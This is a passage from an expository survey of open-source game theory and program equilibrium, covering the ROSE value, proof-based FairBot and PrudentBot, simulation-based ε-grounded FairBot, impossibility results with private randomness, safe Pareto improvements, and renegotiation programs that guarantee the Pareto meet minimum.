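In a third example, player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever player 2 cooperates, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 still refuses to let player 2 earn more than player 1. Every outcome in which player 2 always cooperates is then acceptable to both and Pareto-optimal, including one in which player 1 always defects and player 2 gets −1. The procedure chooses among these outcomes arbitrarily. Player 2 could have secured 0 by defecting, so nonexploited bargaining guarantees the minimax payoff only to players whose fair sets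 exclude outcomes that give them less. An outcome that is Pareto-optimal among the mutually acceptable ones may also be inefficient in the game as a whole, as with the outcome that gives each player 0.77.

Garrabrant and colleagues planned to carry out the procedure with a cooperative oracle, which is a kind of reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that programs can consult about what other programs will do, even when those programs consult the same device. More than one set of answers can be consistent. For example, if two programs each match the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability is consistent. A cooperative oracle would choose answers that are roughly Pareto-optimal for the programs involved, which in this example means full cooperation. It has to ignore uninvolved programs, because for every program with some goal there is another with the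 opposite goal, so no answer could be better for all of them.

The approach turns the joint problem of dividing the gains into a separate problem for each player, who decides what to regard as fair. Garrabrant described that problem as "still wide open". He later stopped working on the series and said that Diffractor had continued it.

### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a division that depends less on threats, called the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"). Suppose that player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 then replies. Left alone, player 2 would choose the reply with the highest u₂. Player 1 instead pays player 2 just enough to choose the reply with the highest total. The most that player 1 can keep in this way is

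X₁ = max over s₁ of [ max over s₂ of (u₁ + u₂) − max over s₂ of u₂ ].

Player 2 can then offer to move to the outcome with the highest total payoff, s, giving player 1 X₁ and keeping the remaining s − X₁. A coin toss decides who commits first, so on average player 1 gets ½s + ½(X₁ − X₂). This has the same form as the earlier divisions, with X₁ and X₂ in place of the disagreement payoffs.

In the peace-or-damage game, X₁ is 10 − 5 = 5. X₂ is also 5, because player 1 has no reply to buy and player 2's best action pays 5. The division is (5, 5), so threatening damage earns nothing. Player 1 also gains nothing from being able to destroy a fixed amount of player 2's payoff whatever player 2 does, because using that ability would reduce both terms in the brackets equally and leave X₁ the same. Unlike an equilibrium fallback, the ROSE value with transferable payoffs is always a single division.

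A threat that depends on what the other player does can still benefit the player who makes it. Suppose player 2 chooses between A, which gives payoffs (0, 6), and B, which gives (4, 2). The ROSE value is (0, 6). Now suppose player 1 sets a trap that reduces player 2's payoff from A to 0 and leaves B unchanged. This raises X₁ from 0 to 4, because player 2's best alternative under the trap is only 2. The division becomes (2, 4), and a harsher trap doesn't change it. Under Nash's method, the same trap raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 3, and a harsher one raises it to 4. Diffractor acknowledges the weakness, and notes that such threats are rewarded in proportion to what they gain for the player who makes them instead of the harm they would do.

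The ROSE value also has the sprinkler problem. With two working sprinklers, it gives the neighbours (3, 3). If player 2's sprinkler breaks, player 1 would water anyway, so player 2 need not pay extra and gets 5. Another objection involves a baker who can give a customer a loaf or throw it away. The baker gains nothing from throwing it away, so under the ROSE value the customer need pay only a cent. The rule treats withholding a benefit like threatening harm, and leaves the baker unable to recover the cost of the ingredients. The commenter who raised this objection suggested having the baker and the customer agree on a price before the baking starts.

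Diffractor first tried to extend the value to more players by combining two-group values in the manner of Shapley, but found a counterexample to the minimax guarantee involving a bomb in a shared house. The bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it does not, while the residents lose far more than 1 if it explodes. The bomb can secure 0 by exploding, but this method gives it only slightly more than −1, because nearly every group that includes the bomb bears its loss from not exploding. Diffractor's final version has the players commit one after another in a random order, and gives each of them at least the payoff they can secure alone.

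Without transferable payoffs, a game can have several ROSE points, and Diffractor had no proof that every game has at least one. Diffractor suggested that players who favour different points could bargain again over which to use, with less at stake in each round. A commenter replied that the rounds approach the Pareto frontier without ever reaching it, and that one obstinate player could still put everything at risk over the small amount left to bargain for.

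## 2014 to 2026: what robust programs can reach

Tennenholtz's programs can support every efficient payoff above the minimax point, but they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Later researchers wanted programs that respond to another program's behavior, however it is written. A program can determine that behavior by proving a statement about the other program or by running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both methods lead to mutual cooperation. In other games, the payoffs that programs can reach with these methods depend on how complex the programs are allowed to be and what random numbers they can use.

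### Two programs that each wait for a proof

Barasz and colleagues published FairBot, a program based on an idea from Vladimir Slepnev, who also invented Freaky Fairness. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because a number can encode a program's text.

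If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its owner therefore gets at least 1, the minimax payoff, and the other player gets at most 2.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. This result is harder to see, since each cooperates only if the other provably does, and it seems that neither can go first. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

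Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), then PA proves P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot,

□A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so

□(A and B) → (A and B).

All of this follows from the programs' definitions, so PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

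Whether the argument leads to cooperation or defection depends on which action requires a proof. Two programs that defect if they find a proof that the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, will defect against each other by the same reasoning.

The LessWrong post *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains a version, suggested by James Payor, in which the proof of cooperation is elementary. A program betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will not betray it. If another program provably cooperates with a fair program, it provably does not betray the fair program, so the fair program cooperates too. Fair programs therefore never betray another program. If two fair programs can each prove that the other is fair, each can prove that the other will not betray it,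 and both cooperate. Showing that this definition of fairness is equivalent to FairBot's still requires Löb's theorem.

Because these arguments depend on what the programs do rather than on their source text, FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other. They cooperate even if they search for proofs from different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common for the argument to hold.

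### Proofs of limited length, and PrudentBot

A computer could not run FairBot as defined above, because no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version stops after searching all proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

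The programs do not have to be copies or use the same k. It is enough that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and that each searches through longer proofs when the other program's text is longer. If the proof system can describe its own proofs efficiently, an extra allowance of seven times the square of the other program's length would be enough.

Critch also considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Even in this setting, no program can earn 3 against FairBot. Printing "defect" at the last moment would have no effect on what the other program prints, but a program that did so would not be FairBot. A FairBot reading it would find no proof that it cooperates, so it would defect.

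FairBot has a weakness of its own. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 where defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

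PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot is as safe from exploitation as FairBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. The resulting payoffs of 3 and 0 are efficient, but CooperateBot's owner gets less than the minimax payoff and would do better with almost any of the other programs.

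### Proof-based programs in other games

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about how the other program acts towards them and towards simpler programs. In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Mennen (2017) asks how well modal agents do in other games.

The first difficulty appears in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, either player can win half the time by tossing the coin. Modal agents always choose a definite action, and picking an agent at random does not help. There are only countably many modal agents, so however player 1 randomizes, some finite set contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as player 2 likes. Mennen shows that player 2 can always find one agent that beats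 every agent in such a set.

The construction works because one can calculate a modal agent's action in stages, each depending on earlier ones, and the action stops changing after finitely many stages. At each stage, the winning agent takes the action that would have beaten its opponent at the previous stage, and it continues until every agent in the set has settled on an action. Player 1 can do the same to player 2, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win with probability 1, and no equilibrium exists. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the minimax payoff of the base game is ½, but neither player can secure more than 0. Agents that can output probabilities avoid this problem because each can toss a fair coin.

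Mennen proves that picking agents at random also lets the players produce any joint probability distribution over their actions, even though they draw their agents independently. Player 1 draws from a set with one agent for each cell of the payoff table, and the other players' agents work out from player 1's agent which cell it stands for. Player 1's agents encode the cell in how they would act if PA or certain extensions of it were inconsistent, which does not affect how they really act. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could choose with equal probability between an agent for slot 1 and an agent for slot 2, and player 2's agent could follow. Each player's expected payoff would then be 2. But this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would rather submit the agent for slot 1 every time. The joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem because neither player controls the draw.

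Mennen's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploitation pays much more than usual:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is inefficient here. If two players independently cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 8p − 7p², which peaks at 23/7 (about 3.29) when p = 4/7. If a fair coin decided who exploits whom, each would expect 5.

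Four modal agents can replace the coin. Player 1 picks X₁ or X₂ at random, and player 2 picks Y₁ or Y₂. X₁ exploits Y₁ and X₂ exploits Y₂, but in the other two pairings player 2's agent exploits player 1's. Each player is therefore the exploiter half the time. However, player 2 could submit DefectBot instead and exploit both X₁ and X₂.

To prevent this, Mennen replaces each of the four agents with an infinite ladder of agents, whose rungs have probabilities of 5%, 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. An agent on the Y₂ ladder cooperates only with programs that every lower rung of the Y₁ ladder exploits, and the other ladders follow similar rules. Suppose that player 1 looks for a program that exploits agents on the Y₂ ladder. A program that exploits only the lowest rung gets at most 10 there, at most 2 from the rest of that ladder and at most 1 from the Y₁ ladder. Its expected payoff is at most

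0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.9.

A program that climbs higher exploits more agents but must also let more agents exploit it, and its expected payoff never exceeds 5. The efficient payoffs (5, 5) are therefore equilibrium payoffs.

The ladders must be infinite. Suppose a player used only agents up to some limit of complexity and had an expected payoff above 2. The most complex of these agents, X, would have to exploit some agent Y, because no outcome without exploitation gives a player more than 2. Y's owner could do better by replacing Y with a program that recognises X and defects against it, but otherwise almost always gets the same results as Y. The original agents were therefore not in equilibrium.

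This limit also applies to agents that can output probabilities if the players want an efficient outcome. Efficient payoffs in this game always add up to 10, which requires one player to exploit the other every time. If an agent randomised its action, sometimes neither player would exploit the other.

Bounded agents can still meet a weaker standard. Mennen proves that every game whose payoffs are algebraic numbers has an equilibrium in which each player submits a single agent, which may output probabilities, and no other choice of single agents would be better for everyone. The payoffs must be algebraic so that PA can settle questions about them. The construction starts from a Nash equilibrium of the base game and picks an efficient outcome that is at least as good for every player. Each agent plays its part in that outcome if it can prove that the others will do the same, and otherwise plays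 its Nash equilibrium strategy. Löb's theorem again ensures that the agents find these proofs.

In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, this method gives each player 23/7 instead of 5. In Chicken, it can raise each player's payoff from 14/3, in the mixed equilibrium, to 6. The threat is to play a Nash equilibrium, as in Friedman's theorem for repeated games, so the method covers only outcomes at least as good as some Nash equilibrium, not everything down to the minimax payoffs. Mennen thought it plausible that every game has an efficient equilibrium if the agents can be arbitrarily complex, but left the question open.

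### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Running the other program is simpler than proving things about it, and it works on programs that are too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks. But two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program with ε-grounded FairBot as the opponent and copies the other program's action.

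When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each simulated program either cooperates immediately or starts another simulation. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, it takes nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both FairBots always cooperate.

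To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player switches to a program that defects with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting always gains a player 1, and the other player's defection always costs 2. The deviator therefore expects

2 + q − 2(1 − ε)q,

which is no more than 2 as long as ε is at most ½. Against DefectBot, an ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε on average, slightly less than the minimax payoff.

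Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. The same method can turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs, but only if they depend solely on the other player's last move, because the program has only one simulated action to respond to.

A post on the same forum, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, tries to avoid nested simulations. Its first program runs the opponent once against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. But an opponent can cooperate only with programs that ignore their opponent's text and exploit all others. The second program replaces every simulation of itself in the opponent's text with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited opponent could still defect. Two copies of this program defect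 against each other, because neither contains a simulation for the other to replace.

### Three players

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two new simulations instead of one. If h is the probability that a program halts, then

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below ½ the halting probability is the smaller one. With ε = 0.1, the programs would halt only one time in nine.

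A program could instead pick one of the other players at random to simulate. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2. If one player defects more often, so do the others, and that player loses more than it gains when ε is at most ⅓.

It fails when the punisher has to know who defected first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or from player 3 to player 2. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, which is more than the 3 that player 3 can take away by also defecting, so player 1 has to join in the punishment. But if player 1's program simulates player 2's and the simulation defects, the result doesn't show whether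 player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3, and punishing the wrong player would give 3 units to the cheater.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program determine in advance which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the number of entries before the first one below ε is the number of rounds already played. If that number is zero, the program plays its opening move. Otherwise, it reconstructs the earlier rounds by simulating all the programs, itself included, on the same sequence with some of the first entries removed. Removing entries puts the simulated programs in earlier rounds, so the simulations eventually reach the first round. The program then has the full history and can identify who defected first.

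A program's input doesn't show whether it is running in a simulation or in the real game. A program written to defect in the real game therefore risks defecting in a simulation too, where the other programs can see it. The simulations still multiply, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite if programs recalculate every result. But each round has only one distinct result per player, so programs that store results finish in a reasonable expected time.

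### The full range, with shared random numbers

The results depend on whether all the programs receive the same random sequence. If they do, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation supports every payoff profile that meets two conditions:

- The players can produce it with shared randomness.
- It gives every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

This result holds for any number of players and covers (2, 2) in the Scheduling Game, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out. It does not cover profiles that give someone exactly the minimax payoff, such as (1, 2.5) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

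The proof translates the program game into a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Programs may also have private random numbers, but if a simulated program uses them, the other programs treat it as if it had hidden its action and can punish it.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to share. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and nobody hires a lawyer, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three pirates get 9. Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, so no pirate's minimax payoff is more than 9. The outcome (10, 10, 10) is efficient and gives every pirate more than their minimax payoff.

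With shared random numbers, each program can cooperate until it sees that a program deviated in an earlier round, and hire a lawyer from then on. A defector gains at most 4 if it first defects in the real game, and loses at least 1 if the others have already seen it defect in a simulation. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so defecting does not raise its expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

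### What private random numbers leave out of reach

If each program has its own random sequence, the pirates cannot sustain (10, 10, 10). Suppose that pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability ¾, using an entry of its sequence that stays the same in every round of a simulation. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1's, the simulation shows pirate 1 defecting either in every round or in none, so pirate 2's program detects the deviation at most ¾ of the time. The same is true of pirate 3's program, and the two detect the deviation independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

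If the other two respond to a detected defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, or 13 on average. Her expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, she still gets 14 whenever she defects, which alone contributes 10.5 to her expected payoff. No mixture of the two responses holds her payoff lower, so she gains by deviating.

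Cooper and colleagues turn this into a general condition on the targets that their programs can sustain. For two players with target strategies (t₁, t₂), player 2 needs a rule S that assigns a punishment to each deviation d, such that

u₁(t₁, t₂) ≥ u₁( (1 − q)t₁ + qd, (1 − q)t₂ + qS(d) )

for every d and every probability q. In other words, player 1 must not gain by deviating with probability q if player 2 punishes with the same probability but independently. Player 2's payoff must satisfy the corresponding condition. Every equilibrium of these programs meets both conditions. Conversely, a target is sustainable if deviating always costs at least some fixed multiple of q, which leaves room for the small chance that ε adds of missing a deviation.

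Mutual swerving in Chicken passes this test. If both players independently dare with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 6 − 3q − 3q², which is less than 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the test rules out no payoffs above minimax. Each player's payoff there is the sum of a part that depends only on player 1's action and a part that depends only on player 2's, so it makes no difference whether deviation and punishment happen together. For every game of this kind, with any number of players, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation supports all payoffs that are strictly above minimax and feasible without shared randomness. The three-player game with transfers is one of these games, and everyone cooperates in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

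Even a two-player game can fail the test. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4:

| | Keep everything | Return $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the $3** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Send it** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The payoff (4, 2) is efficient and above the minimax point, (3, 0), for both players. But if player 2 is greedy with probability q and player 1 withholds the money with the same probability, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = ¼ this is 2.25, more than the 2 it gets by being fair.

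Another simulation-based pair of programs can support (4, 2). Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program simulates it twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both simulations are fair. If player 2 instead submitted a program that is greedy with probability q, it would earn (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than 2. The simulations end because player 2's program does not simulate anyone.

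Tricks of this kind do not help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain (10, 10, 10) without shared random numbers, provided that the programs do not punish others by running forever. Any such program is in effect in some random round, and it can see only deviations that began in earlier rounds. Suppose that pirate 1 defects from round t onwards, where t is the latest round that she reaches with probability at least ¾. Punishing her by defecting would still leave her at least 10.5, so the others must hire lawyers, and both have to notice. Let p be her probability of defecting and r the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, she gains unless

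4p(1 − r) ≤ r.

Since p is at least ¾, r must also be at least ¾, so pirate 2 must reach round t + 1 at least ¾ of the time. By the same argument applied to pirate 2, pirate 1 must reach round t + 2 at least ¾ of the time. But t is the last round she reaches that often, so the punishment cannot work. Simulation without shared random numbers therefore cannot reach (10, 10, 10), which Tennenholtz's theorem covers.

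It is still unknown how far robust programs fall short of the benchmark in two-player games. Cooper and colleagues show that their impossibility argument does not rule out an efficient outcome strictly above minimax if no pair of small independent deviations would leave both players at least as well off. They do not know whether programs can reach all of these outcomes.

The players might also create the shared random numbers themselves, by putting random bit strings in their programs and combining them as in the joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues. However, a finite string allows only a limited number of rounds. A program that could detect the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with longer strings this would take too much computation and happen too rarely to be worth much, but they leave the details to future work.

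### When different kinds of program meet

Programs that cooperate with programs of the same type may still fail to cooperate with other types. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let A be the statement that the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If A has a proof, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. Together these give □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A, and both programs cooperate, much as FairBot does against itself.

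PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and with ε = 0.1 its owner gets 1.2 on average while the owner of the ε-grounded program gets 0.9.

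Oesterheld also includes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Any two of these four kinds of program cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most ⅔ for Oesterheld's payoffs, or ½ for those used here. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

This compatibility does not extend to every sensible program. A commenter on *is there only one fairbot* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the other program cooperates. It cooperates with its copies and no program can exploit it, but PrudentBot defects against it. To confirm that this program defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot would have to prove in PA+1 that PA+1 is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA+1 is consistent. A PrudentBot that used a stronger system for this check would cooperate with the program,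 but would still defect against similar programs that require more layers of proof.

Time limits cause failures too. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. This program can cooperate, but it defects against any opponent that takes too long to run.

Oesterheld's result also concerns a game in which all four kinds of program target the same outcome, mutual cooperation. In Chicken, programs with incompatible targets could simulate each other correctly and still both dare, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

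## 2021 to 2026: the Pareto meet minimum as a guarantee

### Two sensible programs that never meet

In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1 submits "always slot 1" and player 2 submits "always slot 2". The players never meet, and both get 0. These programs are not in equilibrium, since either player could switch to the other's slot and get 1. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each program can be the best choice given what its owner believes about the other.

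Player 1 might think that player 2 has submitted one of two programs. One always goes to slot 2. The other goes to slot 1 if player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1", and to slot 2 otherwise. Player 2 might well write the second program, because it meets in slot 2 with any opponent willing to go there and still meets in slot 1 with an opponent who always insists on it. If player 1 gives the second program probability p, then "always slot 1" earns player 1 an average of 3p. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2 goes to slot 2, so player 1 earns at most 1. Insisting on slot 1 is therefore best if p is at least 1/3. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both insist and they don't meet.

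In a subjective equilibrium, a concept from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, which may be mistaken. Players in such an equilibrium can get less than their minimax payoff. Both players here get 0, though each could have secured 3/7 by randomising, because each wrongly expected to do better than that.

### Improvements that need no forecast

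One remedy would be to correct the players' beliefs, but it may be unclear what they should believe. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* poses the problem as a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. With the payoffs used here, 5 each is better than the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 14/3, and worse than mutual swerving, which gives each player 6. A driver who expects to dare while the other swerves would turn down the $5.

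In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which first appeared in 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the question by improving every outcome that might occur instead of the average. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will send one, and if both also demand the desert, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should demand or yield exactly as they would have in the old one, but a clash of demands now does the countries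 no harm.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. It needs no probabilities, but it assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that some program equilibrium implements any such improvement if default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff. They use Tennenholtz's construction, with the new game as the target and, in this case, demanding the desert with an army as the punishment.

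Improving every outcome is a demanding standard. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives may end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), although (3, 3) is also available. If the two lopsided outcomes are equally likely, each player gets 2 on average by default, so both would gain on average by always choosing (3, 3). But this is not a safe improvement, because the player who would have received 4 would get only 3.

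The same obstacle arises in the Scheduling Game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study improvements through token games, which they introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). The players choose tokens that mean nothing in themselves, having committed to act in the real game according to the combination that comes up. To keep the structure of the original game, a token game must change each player's payoffs by a rule of the form

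new payoff = m × old payoff + b, with m above 0.

In the Scheduling Game, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both efficient, so neither can change without making a player worse off. Each player's rule must leave the payoffs 3 and 1 unchanged, which requires m = 1 and b = 0, so a missed meeting still gives each player 0. In some other games, players can do better if they can also commit to destroying part of their own payoffs or to paying each other, but neither ability helps here.

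Selling the risk to an outsider does help. The players commit to meet in slot 1 whatever the tokens show, for a total payoff of 4. They then make transfers so that each player keeps what the tokens would have earned them, and the surplus goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. That right pays 4 when the tokens miss each other, 2 when they match on slot 3, and nothing otherwise. If the outsider expects the fully mixed equilibrium, in which the players' payoffs total 6/7 on average, the right is worth 4 − 6/7 = 22/7. The players split the price equally, so each gets 11/7 in advance and expects 3/7 from the tokens. Each player therefore expects 2 in total, as much as from a fair coin between slots 1 and 2. The scheme requires payoffs that the players can transfer like money, and a buyer who cannot influence how they choose.

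Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the different kinds of improvement on randomly generated two-player games, with three to nine actions per player and 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments made improvements much more common and much larger than they were under earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder to settle which improvement to use, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

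Choosing among improvements is also a bargaining problem. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have a second way to avoid war, in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if their demands conflict. Aliceland prefers this version and Bobbesia prefers the original. If each insists on its favourite, they may still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whatever improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Such a player will often still gain from avoiding conflict, but lets the other side choose the improvement.

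### Rabin's bound with and without correct beliefs

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) is how far players might improve on a failed bargain without settling that dispute. It grew out of Rabin's work on communication before a game, which he circulated in 1991 and published in 1994. In his model, players can voluntarily agree to play any Nash equilibrium. Rabin rejected the strong form of two common hypotheses, that communication leads to a Nash equilibrium and that, if it does, the equilibrium is efficient. He established weaker results, chiefly the lower bound set by each player's worst efficient equilibrium. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* limited the negotiations to a few equilibria that stand out and explored how this can make the results more efficient.

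The bound depends on what players know about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues explain that Rabin used two solution concepts. In a negotiated equilibrium, players know each other's strategies except for the results of random draws, and in bargaining problems each gets at least the PMM payoff. Under negotiated rationalizability, players can be wrong about each other, and the bound fails. Vasco Santos found a similar result in 2000 for players who take turns to speak. The two programs that fail to coordinate in the Scheduling Game are closer to Rabin's second case. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask whether programs that read each other can restore the bound when their owners' beliefs are wrong.

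### Programs that renegotiate

They start with what they call a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, run the default program against it.
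2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same new one, play the new one. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, both rules could replace every missed meeting with a meeting in slot 3. Two players whose defaults are fixed on different slots would then get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

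A player seems to have nothing to lose by adding such a rule, provided the other program treats a renegotiation program no worse than it would treat the default inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume this. If the rules disagree, the result is the same as before, and if they agree, it is at least as good. The harder problem is that the two rules must name the same outcome. If player 1's rule sends missed meetings to slot 1 and player 2's rule sends them to slot 2, the players still get nothing.

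DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Player 1 could accept (3, 1) and every outcome that is worse for both players. Player 1 would then get 3 if player 2 also accepts (3, 1), and often more than 0 if player 2 does not.

Player 1 could end up worse off by also accepting (1, 1) in every case. Suppose that against some program, player 1 would otherwise reach (1.5, 0.75), which the players can produce with shared randomness. If player 2's program also accepts (1, 1), the selection rule may now choose (1, 1), which gives player 1 half a unit less. Player 1 would like to accept (1, 1) only against programs that would otherwise leave it with less. The acceptable set must therefore depend on the other program as well as on the default outcome.

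The outcomes that player 1 should add are those in what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet projection. If the programs would otherwise reach (u₁, u₂), player 1's projection contains every feasible (x₁, x₂) with

x₁ ≥ max(u₁, PMM₁) and x₂ = max(u₂, PMM₂).

If Player 2's payoff was below the PMM, it rises to the PMM. Otherwise, it stays the same. Player 1's payoff can be anything at or above the corresponding level.

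The PMM of the Scheduling Game is (1, 1). Starting from a missed meeting, which pays (0, 0), player 1 adds all outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These form a line from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 adds the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines share only (1, 1), so the programs settle there. If they started from (1.5, 0.75) instead, player 1 would add the line from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2 the line from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5). They would settle at (1.5, 1), which leaves player 1's payoff unchanged.

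Player 1 stops at outcomes that give player 2 a payoff of 1 because player 2 already gets 1 in player 1's favourite outcome, (3, 1). If player 1 also offered (2, 2), player 2 would have a reason to refuse (3, 1) and hold out for (2, 2). An offer that gives player 2 no more than (3, 1) does not seem to create such a reason.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues begins with any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their PMM payoff. Now extend every player's program by adding the projection to its acceptable set. The extended programs give every player at least their PMM payoff, and they are still a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs. The theorem has four conditions:

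- The players can produce the outcomes in the projections, which a shared random source makes possible.
- The selection rule is transitive. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the new choice is at least as good for everyone too.
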